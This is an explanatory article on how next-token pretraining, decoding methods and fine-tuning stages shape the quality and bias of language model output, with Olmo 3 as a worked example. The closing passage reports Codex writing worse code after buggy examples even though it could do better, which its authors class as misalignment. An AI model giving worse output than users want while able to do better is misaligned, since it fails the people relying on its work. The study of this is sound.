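# How next-token pretraining shapes the quality and bias of language model outputs, and how fine-tuning changes them

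## What is a language model trained to do, and in what stages?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train a model in two broad phases, first to predict text in an enormous body of human writing, most of it from the web, and then, on far less material, to answer requests. The writing in the first phase includes encyclopedias and scientific papers, but also rumour, insults and hasty forum posts. We need evidence to tell how much of the bad writing passes into the model's own output and how much the second phase removes, and understanding that evidence requires some technical background.

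### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. A common way to choose them is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words and most misspelled ones stay in several pieces. The corpus, the body of text a model is trained on, becomes one very long sequence of tokens.

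Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probabilities add up to 1. After "I like to eat", a decent model gives "bread" a much higher probability than "rocks". The numbers inside the model that determine these probabilities are called its parameters, and there are usually billions of them.

Next-token prediction adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually comes next in the corpus gets a high probability. The penalty is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. For a text of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, the average loss is

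L = −(1/n) · [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

where p(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Take the sentence "The dog barked." with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Token | Probability given what precedes it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| barked | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The total loss is 10.13 and the average per token is 2.53. Had the model given "barked" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token would have been 0.69 instead of 3.00. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that occurred, so truth, spelling and tone matter only as far as they help to predict those tokens. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small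 change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it.

### From probabilities to text

To generate text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program picks one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end. The rule for picking is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts sampling by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

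This choice affects how often a model's faults appear in its output. Suppose that at some point in a text a model gives "definitely" a probability of 98% and "definately" 2% (treating each as one token for simplicity). Sampling at temperature 1 produces the misspelling about once in 50 tries, and sampling at temperature 0.6 about once in 660. Greedy decoding never produces it. Many systems also apply a cutoff called top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a given total. A top-p of 0.95 would exclude the misspelling. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, uses temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for most of its tests of fine-tuned models. But lower temperatures, top-p and greedy decoding all favour the most probable tokens, right or wrong, so if the model gave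 the misspelling a probability of 60%, greedy decoding would produce it every time.

### The stages of training

Companies rarely publish what goes into their strongest models, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the training data, the code and the models from each stage with its *Olmo 3* announcement in November 2025. The Olmo 3 models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, which is small next to the leading commercial systems of 2026. They come in several versions, including Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model was trained in the following stages.

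| Stage | What goes in | Amount | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic documents, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | Log loss |
| Midtraining | Selected web text, maths, code, questions with answers | 100 billion tokens | Log loss |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining text | 50 billion tokens | Log loss |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with an example answer | 2,152,112 prompts | Log loss on the example answers |
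| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | 259,922 prompts | Which answer is better |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a way to score answers | 171,950 prompts | A score for each answer the model writes |

Pretraining takes most of the computing time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 47 days of computing to reach the finished base model and about 9 days for everything after it. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 1.4 million updates to its parameters, each based on a batch of about 4 million tokens.

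To prepare the training text, the team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, documents of unusual length, heavy repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page, using mostly chatbot conversations and answers to questions as examples of good text, and text from a general web collection as examples of bad text. The team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. "Quality" in such a pipeline therefore means resemblance to a certain kind of text, so a page can score well and still be false. In the final mix, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

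The team used log loss even to choose the proportions of the training data. They trained many tiny models on different mixes, measured how well each one predicted the reference answers to test questions, and solved for the mix with the lowest predicted average loss. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, so "The dog barked." would score 0.97.

**Midtraining** continues with the same objective on selected text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than fine-tuning. In Olmo 3, midtraining used one sixtieth as much text as pretraining but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8. A short further stage on long documents then lets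 the model handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

The result is the base model. Recent base models are trained on synthetic data as well as human web text. More than a quarter of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens come from synthetic questions with answers, written-out reasoning and examples of instructions being followed, much of it written by other language models. Comparing this base model with its fine-tuned versions therefore understates the effect of answer-like training data, because the base model has already been trained on some.

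**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** keeps the log loss but trains the model to predict demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. People wrote the demonstrations for some early systems, but other models wrote most of those for Olmo 3. The Think version trained on about 2.27 million examples, with reasoning and answers mainly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct version starts from the Think version after its SFT, then trains on its own 2.15 million examples, where GPT-4.1 replaced older models as the writer of many answers.

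**Preference training** is the first stage in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Each example contains a prompt and two answers, one labeled as better. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a reward model. Ettinger and colleagues labeled many of these pairs without a human or model judging the answers. They took one answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the other from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, and assumed the larger model's answer was better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

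**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** has the model write answers, which a program checks. For a maths problem, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests, and for instructions such as a word limit, it checks that the answer meets every constraint. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives every right answer a value of +0.75 and every wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. Every token in an answer gets the same value, including the tokens of a clumsy sentence in a correct answer. If all eight answers earn the same reward, their values are all zero and the model can't learn from them, so the team discards the group.

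"Verifiable" is a loose label here too, because 29% of the prompts in the Instruct model's reinforcement learning are chat prompts. No program can check whether a chat reply is good, so another language model scores each reply between 0 and 1.

### A base model and a fine-tuned model on the same request

Imagine a request to summarise a post in one sentence, followed by the post: the writer broke up with her best friend last spring, the friend's birthday is on Friday, and should she wish her a happy birthday? A base model trained only on web text continues the document. On a forum, what follows such a post is often a reply, so a likely continuation is "Don't do it, I texted mine and regretted it for weeks." If the page looks like a school worksheet, the continuation may be a second exercise. A fine-tuned model would write something like "The writer has fallen out with her best friend and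 is unsure whether to send birthday wishes." (These outputs are illustrations, not transcripts.)

The base model can often produce the summary too, if the prompt is the post followed by "TL;DR". Forum users put this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before summaries of their own posts, so a summary is a probable continuation. It will resemble the summaries forum users write, so it may be careless.

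Measurements on Olmo 3 are consistent with the ability being present but unreliable. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the 7-billion-parameter models on grade-school maths problems. The base model got 56% right on a single attempt and the finished Think model got 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every model they tested, including the base, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. Some of the base model's skill must come from midtraining, which included a lot of synthetic maths, so the result is little evidence of what a model learns from web text alone. The fine-tuned models also gave much less varied answers.

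### Quality and bias

Research on summaries provides terms for describing quality. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) defines the same four criteria. An accurate summary includes only what is in the post it summarizes, does not mix up people and does not mislead. A summary with good coverage includes the information a reader needs to understand the situation. A coherent summary is easy to understand on its own and "free of English errors".

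That last definition combines clarity with correct form, but a misspelled sentence may be perfectly clear. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) told its raters that being understandable generally matters more than being free of grammar errors. Separating the two is more useful and gives quality four parts: accuracy, coverage, coherence (a reader can follow the text) and correct form (spelling, grammar and any requested format). Accuracy means agreement with the facts, except in summarisation, where it means agreement with the source. A faithful summary of a false post is therefore accurate as a summary, even though it spreads the falsehood.

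An output can do well on one part and badly on another. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which examines using feedback from AI in place of human feedback, compares two summaries of a post much like the one above. The first scores 9 for accuracy and 6 for coverage. The second scores 8 for coverage but gets a fact wrong and scores 4 for accuracy. The first wins overall, 7 to 4. Different weights could have reversed that result, and the weights do vary. For news articles, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* asked raters to put less emphasis on fluid sentences, because the human-written reference summaries had started out as bullet points.

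Bias is a systematic preference for a group, a view or a form, such as writing surgeons in stories as men rather than women, favoring one side of a political dispute, or giving long answers rather than short ones. A preference is systematic if it shows across many outputs. A single story about a male surgeon is not evidence of bias, but a hundred stories with 95 male surgeons may be, even if each is well written and free of errors. A claim of bias also needs a baseline, which could be equal shares of men and women, the shares among real surgeons, or the shares in the corpus. The same hundred stories can look biased relative to one baseline but not another.

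## Why does a good predictor of text not necessarily write good text?

Log loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, but readers care whether the model's own text is good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) cited this gap as a reason to train a summariser on people's preferences, and its introduction gives three causes. First, log loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. Second, it trains a model to assign probability to every human-written example, including the poor ones. Third, a model generating text builds on its own earlier words, which may be unlike the text it trained on. The paper was discussing fine-tuning on example summaries, but the argument also applies to pretraining, which uses the same loss.

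### A perfect predictor copies the faults

Take a context, perhaps a hurried forum reply, in which 10% of writers put "definately" and 90% put "definitely". If a model gives the misspelling a probability of p and the correct spelling 1 − p, its average loss at this word is

−0.1 · ln p − 0.9 · ln(1 − p)

| Model's probability for "definately" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 |
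| 0.02 | 0.409 |
| 0.001 | 0.692 |
| 0 | infinite |

The loss is lowest at 0.1, the writers' own rate. A model that almost never misspells the word has about the same loss as one that gives each spelling a probability of 0.5. More generally, if q is a token's share in the corpus and p is the model's probability for it, the average loss exceeds its minimum by the sum of q · ln(q/p) over all tokens. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities equal the corpus's and positive otherwise.

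If writers misspell "definitely" as "definately" one time in ten, a perfect predictor of their text, sampled at temperature 1, will do the same. Greedy decoding would hide this misspelling, and any other error that is less common than the correct form, but the model would still give "definately" a probability of 10%.

The 10% figure applies to one context, though. After three paragraphs of careful prose, perhaps 1% of writers misspell the word, and a perfect predictor would match that rate too. It writes like the people who might have produced the text so far, rather than like the average person on the web.

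Log loss can make an imperfect model's output worse than its corpus. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that the loss has no upper limit, so a model must leave some probability for every odd example, even if that makes ordinary examples less likely. They illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to two clusters of data, with valid examples on the left and invalid ones on the right. The curve with the lowest log loss stretches over both clusters, and its peak, which is the model's most likely output, falls between them, where there is hardly any data. A language model is far more flexible than one bell curve, so the damage depends on how well it can distinguish the two kinds of text.

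Kang and Hashimoto prefer to train a model to produce samples that a classifier can't distinguish from human text. The penalty under this objective is bounded, so a few bad training examples do little harm. But the objective is still to match human text as it is, so a model that fully achieved it would write no better than its sources.

### The loss ignores where the rest of the probability goes

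Suppose a training text reads "The shop closed in the autumn", and the model gives "autumn" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that word is 0.69 whether the model gives the remaining probability to "fall", which means the same thing, or to "spring", which would make the sentence false.

Over a large corpus the difference does show up to some extent, because other writers will report the same event with "fall", and the model that favoured "spring" has a high loss on their texts. With unlimited data and capacity, the model would give the wrong date only as much probability as matches how often writers get it wrong. The problem is greater for a model that can't get everything right, because training then favours whatever lowers the total loss most. A tiny improvement in guessing the wording can lower it about four times as much as getting a decisive fact right. In a text of 1,000 tokens, for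 example, raising the probability of every token from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the total loss by 19.8, while raising the probability of one decisive fact from 0.01 to 0.99 lowers it by 4.6.

The loss also depends little on which token the model ranks first, yet greedy decoding uses only that token. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to likelihood training in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. Their other objection is that likelihood training trains a model only to predict the next token, not to produce a whole text.

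### Slips during generation

During training, the model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, even where its own guess would have been different. Researchers call this teacher-forcing. During generation, the model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. If each token independently has a 1% chance of a fault, a text of n tokens has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of containing at least one. That chance is 38% for a 48-token summary, the longest in the forum dataset that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used, and 87% for a 200-token text.

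This arithmetic is a popular argument against language models, especially since the AI researcher Yann LeCun put it forward in 2023, but it shows little on its own. By the same formula, a human typist with a 1% error rate would do just as badly. The formula also suits tasks with one right answer better than ordinary writing, where many continuations are acceptable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that tokens differ in how much later text depends on them, and that models stay coherent despite many small errors. A perfect predictor would not have this problem. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so if those are exactly right, sampling produces whole texts of any length in the same proportions as the corpus. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this the chain-rule defence in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

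The worry is more serious if one error makes the next more likely. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares likelihood training with teaching a machine to act by copying demonstrations. A machine taught this way has no example of how to recover once it strays from the situations in the demonstrations, so its errors compound.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The team then rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history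 contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were less affected by the length of the history itself, but even those with over 200 billion parameters did worse after a history full of errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from predicting the likeliest continuation, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. By the same reasoning, a misspelling in the first line of a sampled text makes a careless writer a more likely source of the second. But the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, so writing one token at a time does not necessarily produce the effect. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern.

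A lower error rate also lets a model go longer without a mistake. At an error rate of 1% per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.1%, that rises to about 693 steps.

### Failures that begin in training

The compounding-error explanation assumes that training has produced a fairly accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan's main result is that teacher-forcing can fail to produce one.

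Their task uses a graph in which several paths run outward from a centre. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then names the centre and a goal, which is the end of one path. The answer is the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if one path is 7→12→31, another is 7→45→9, and the goal is 9, the answer is 7, 45, 9. The model must look ahead to choose 45 over 12. The easiest way to find the path is to work backwards from 9, because only one connection leads into it.

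Teacher-forcing gives the model a shortcut. When the model has to predict 9, its input already includes 45 from the training text, so it only needs to look up the connection that starts at 45. This works for every point except the first one after the centre, and it requires no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first step, and a procedure of several stages is very hard to learn from one token that is either right or wrong.

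They trained models on up to 200,000 such graphs until the models predicted the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With d paths to choose from, the models found the right one about once in d tries, no better than guessing. The same happened with GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained model, and with Mamba, which has a different architecture. When the researchers forced a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, as a model using the shortcut would. When they reversed the answers so that each began at the goal, even small models trained from scratch learned the task.

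Choosing more probable tokens can't fix this failure, because the right first step is no more probable than the wrong ones. Changing how the model is trained can fix it. Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier part of the answer during training, which worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit the training data. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models trained to fill in masked tokens solve the task reliably.

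It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary prose. Bachmann and Nagarajan offer a conjecture about novels that move from a conflict to a backstory to a resolution. The author had to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model can learn to predict the resolution from the two parts it has already seen. They expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts and then contrived resolutions, but note that this is hard to test. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to testing it, though with simple, abstract puzzles that imitate wordplay and the design of new problems, not with stories. Models trained to predict the next token memorised too much on these puzzles, and methods that predict several tokens at once produced more varied and original results.

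Developers can also get around the problem while keeping next-token prediction. Earlier theoretical work, which Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss, shows that some multi-step tasks become learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer. Published prose seldom includes the author's plan, but the written-out reasoning that developers now add to midtraining and fine-tuning often includes one.

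### What decoding repairs and what it breaks

If a model gives good text more probability than bad text, an obvious way to get good text is to pick the most probable text. This worked for summaries of forum posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which used greedy decoding for its final evaluations because it beat both higher-temperature sampling and top-p sampling.

A model that predicts text well can still produce very poor open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step in order to find a highly probable whole, the output soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution instead produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". The researchers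 attribute the gibberish to the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get picked too often. Their remedy, top-p sampling, excludes those tokens. Summaries are less prone to these failures because the source text limits what can come next.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate the quality of 100 sentences from across the range of model probabilities. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. The least probable sentences were often nonsense, and the most probable often repeated the prompt.

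Repetition feeds on itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase goes up each time it occurs, even for phrases they had chosen at random. Welleck and colleagues argue that log loss is a main cause, and they tested this by changing it. Their **unlikelihood training** adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared in the context and are not the correct next token:

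loss = −ln p(correct token) − α · [sum of ln(1 − p(c)) over each such token c]

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, one wrong repeat adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.9. A second version has the model generate continuations and penalises the repeated sequences in them. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia articles and measured repetition under greedy decoding. They also report perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss, so lower values mean better prediction.

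| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| With the penalty on earlier tokens | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| With both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

When both models used beam search, raters preferred the one trained with both penalties to the log-loss model 82% of the time. It was slightly worse at predicting text but wrote much better text. Its lead was less certain when the log-loss model used top-p sampling instead. Language researchers preferred it 83% of the time, but ordinary raters preferred it only 59% of the time, which could be chance.

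Unlikelihood training has its own problems. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) found that it nearly eliminated repetition within each of GPT-2's greedy outputs but made the outputs more similar to one another. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) notes that penalizing tokens that appeared earlier in the text can raise the probability of irrelevant ones.

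Better fine-tuning data and larger models later reduced repetition, but it came back in models that write long chains of reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) counts an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. On competition maths problems with greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30% of its answers. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%.

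If the small model had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop no more than the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues propose that it loops more because log loss makes it spread probability across options it can't distinguish. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't distinguish the right step from four others, its loss is lowest when it gives each of the five 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30% and is now the most probable choice. Greedy decoding picks it, and may well pick it again at the next step. A higher temperature breaks the loop, but the right step still has only 14%, so the answers stay longer than they need to be.

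### What a predictor must learn about good text

A good predictor of text must be able to model quality, because the text so far is evidence about its writer. A model that can't tell a careful argument from a sloppy one will predict both worse. But the pretraining loss also favours learning exactly how sloppy arguments go, and it doesn't specify which kind the model should write when someone asks it a question.

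*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a mathematical case for next-token prediction. It examines whether a model gives good answers enough probability for someone to find one by sampling N times and keeping the best. The paper measures this by drawing answers from the training distribution and counting how often the model gives an answer at most 1/N of its probability in that distribution. The less often this happens, the better the model's coverage. The paper proves that next-token prediction improves coverage, and that coverage can improve with less data than the loss needs. Unlike the loss on a whole answer, coverage need not get worse as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the corpus contains good answers at some minimum rate. In one experiment, coverage got worse while the loss kept falling, so the best predictor was not the best model to sample from.

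The Olmo 3 results on grade-school maths are consistent with this, since the base model could solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, but something still has to pick out the right answer from those attempts.

A model's own probabilities can sometimes be used to filter out errors it learned from its training data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling, which favors the most probable moves, can make this happen. If most players find the good move and the rest make different mistakes, the most probable move is the good one. In text, the same method filters out scattered errors like "definately", but not an error that most people make.

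For longer answers, picking the most probable token at each step may miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives one answer a 40% probability and three others 20% each, and only those three begin with the same word. Greedy decoding picks the shared first word, at 60%, and ends up with a 20% answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses power sampling to avoid this. The method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep versions to which the model assigns a higher probability as a whole. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 69.0% for low-temperature sampling and 78.5% for reinforcement learning. Power sampling needed nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

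Later tests of power sampling were less favourable. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, fine-tuned models to match the distribution that power sampling targets. These models matched it far more closely than the sampling methods do, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH500. On the harder AIME 2025, the base model Qwen3-4B scored 13.75% with power sampling and 13.33% with greedy decoding. Across the model and test combinations compared, reinforcement learning beat power sampling by about 5 to 14 points.

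## Do misspellings and careless writing pass into the output?

A misspelling can reach a model's output by two routes. The model may have learned it from the training text, where some misspellings, such as "definately", are common enough for the model to learn how likely they are. The prompt may also contain errors, and a model that predicts how such a text would continue may produce more of them. Researchers study the first route by counting errors in generated text or adding errors to the corpus, and the second by changing the prompt while keeping the model the same.

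### Misspellings in GPT-2's text

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, had the largest version of GPT-2 continue passages from web pages, sampling each token from the 40 most probable. One of the researchers then checked every word in the output that did not appear in the model's 7.7 billion words of training text, and found 754 typographical errors. Of these, 706 were spacing or punctuation errors, such as a missing space after a full stop, and some of those came from the program that split the text into words, not from GPT-2. Only 48 were misspelled words, such as "efforteless" and "oceansic". Human text from the same collection contained far more typos.

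McCoy and colleagues suggest that people have more chances to misspell a word because they type letter by letter, while GPT-2 builds words from larger pieces. The sampling method may also have prevented some misspellings, since it allows only 40 tokens at each step.

But this count leaves out the errors that matter most here, the misspellings a model copies from its training text, because it covers only words that don't appear in that text. GPT-2 could have written "definately" a hundred times without adding to the total. It had plenty of errors to copy, since its training text contained a wrong regular form, such as "becomed" or "teached", for each of the 92 basic irregular verbs in English. The result therefore shows that GPT-2 rarely invents misspellings, but not how often it repeats those in its training text.

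A model can favor the correct spelling of a word even when the prompt asks it to repeat an unusual misspelling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task told models to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo. In one example the sentence contained "prios", and the test was whether the model gave "prios" or "priors" the higher probability when it reached that word. Small models usually copied the typo. Larger ones more often corrected it, although the trend partly reversed in the largest models of some series. Two series of fine-tuned models had an even stronger tendency to correct it.

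### Adding noise to the training text

A more direct test is to damage the training text on purpose. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained small GPT-2 models on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced up to half of the tokens the models had to predict with random tokens from the whole vocabulary, and trained the affected models for longer so that every model saw the same amount of correct text. Replacing half of the tokens to be predicted raised the loss on clean text from 2.87 to 3.59.

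Peng and Jin call this a modest increase. A model that has correctly learned that half of its targets are noise will give each real word half the probability it would otherwise get, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. The measured rise was 0.72, so the model learned English almost as well as it would have from clean text, and it also learned how often noise occurs. At temperature 1, about half the tokens it samples would be random.

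Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, damaged whole samples of text instead. They trained small models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens of web text and, in up to half of the samples, swapped half of the tokens for random ones. For a model of fixed size, their results fit the formula

loss = 3.44 + 1,441 / (D^0.396 · Q^0.401)

where D is the number of training tokens and Q is the share of samples left intact. With 10 billion tokens, damaging half of the samples raises the loss by only 0.05. With 100 million tokens it raises it by 0.31. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than its quality. But the two exponents are almost equal, so by this formula halving Q costs about as much as halving D. The damaged samples did about as much good as no text at all, and no further harm.

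Noise probably did much more harm to Peng and Jin's model because the preceding text gave no sign of when noise was coming. When a whole sample is damaged, a model can use the first few words to predict whether gibberish or ordinary prose will follow. Peng and Jin damaged only the tokens to be predicted, so their model had to allow for noise everywhere. Careless writing can often be recognized from the preceding text too, so a good predictor can keep most bad spelling out of careful prose.

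Noise may still waste some of a model's capacity. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of training sequences with random tokens and examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. The models seemed to use earlier random tokens to predict later ones, as if the noise had a pattern. A short warm-up on artificial sequences, which had structure but no meaning, reduced this tendency. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-parameter model warmed up on 65 million tokens of these sequences needed 49% less natural text to reach the same final loss as a model without the warm-up. The warm-up also helped on clean text, so part of the gain is unrelated to noise. The team also sorted real web text into a cleaner and a noisier part with the help of another model,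 and the gain was larger on the noisier part.

These three studies measured how well the models predict text, and none counted misspellings in what the models wrote. Most of their noise also consisted of random tokens, which are a poor substitute for careless writing because people do not make mistakes at random.

### Errors that many writers share

Lowering the temperature removes errors scattered across many tokens far better than it removes a misspelling that many writers share. Suppose a model gives half of its probability to one obvious next word and divides the other half equally among 50,000 random tokens. At temperature 1 it writes a random token half the time, but at temperature 0.6 it does so only about once in 1,400 tokens. The same change lowers a 10% rate of "definately" to about 2.5%.

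The two kinds of error also affect training differently. Each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and Peng and Jin compared these directions at the start of training on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.52 among clean examples and 0.001 among examples with random targets, so clean examples reinforce one another while random ones mostly cancel out. When half the examples were corrupt, going from 4 to 8 examples per update made the combined clean push 88% stronger and the combined noise only 45% stronger.

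More data does not average out an error that many people share, because the error is consistent, as correct text is. Peng and Jin confirmed this for image classifiers, whose accuracy collapsed under consistent mislabelling, such as calling every wolf a husky, but not under random mislabelling. They did not run the equivalent experiment on a language model, but they did train translation and summarisation models on data in which a poorly trained earlier version of the model had produced half of the target text. The loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They attribute the smaller rise in summarisation to its longer source texts, which leave the model less to guess, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

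McKenzie and colleagues call the copying of shared faults **unwanted imitation**. They expect more of it from larger models, which are better at predicting all patterns, including bad ones. They put only one prize-winning task under this heading, and it tested logic, not spelling. From "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", it follows that John has no pet. People often get such inferences wrong. In most of the model series, the small models accepted the conclusion nearly every time and the large ones rejected it nearly every time.

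This is only weak evidence of a human fallacy that only large models can learn. The correct answer was "Yes" in every example, so a general leaning towards "Yes" or "No" would produce the same scores without any reasoning. GPT-4 got nearly every example right, so the trend did not continue with more capable models.

### Faults in the prompt

Bad output after a flawed prompt is evidence of the second route only if the model could have done better.

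Code is a good place to test this because a program can check whether the output works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on Python code from the software site GitHub. Codex was still trained only to predict the next token, not to follow requests. The researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 short programming problems. They then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three solved ones, with correct solutions in one version and buggy solutions in the other.

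Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no solved examples than with three correct ones, though correct examples may help for other reasons, such as showing the expected format.

Chen and colleagues count this as misalignment rather than a lack of skill. They define a model as misaligned if it gives a worse output than the user wants, even though it can produce the better output and can tell which one the user wants. The results after correct examples show that the model can produce the better output. To argue that it can also tell which output the user wants, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would easily teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code.

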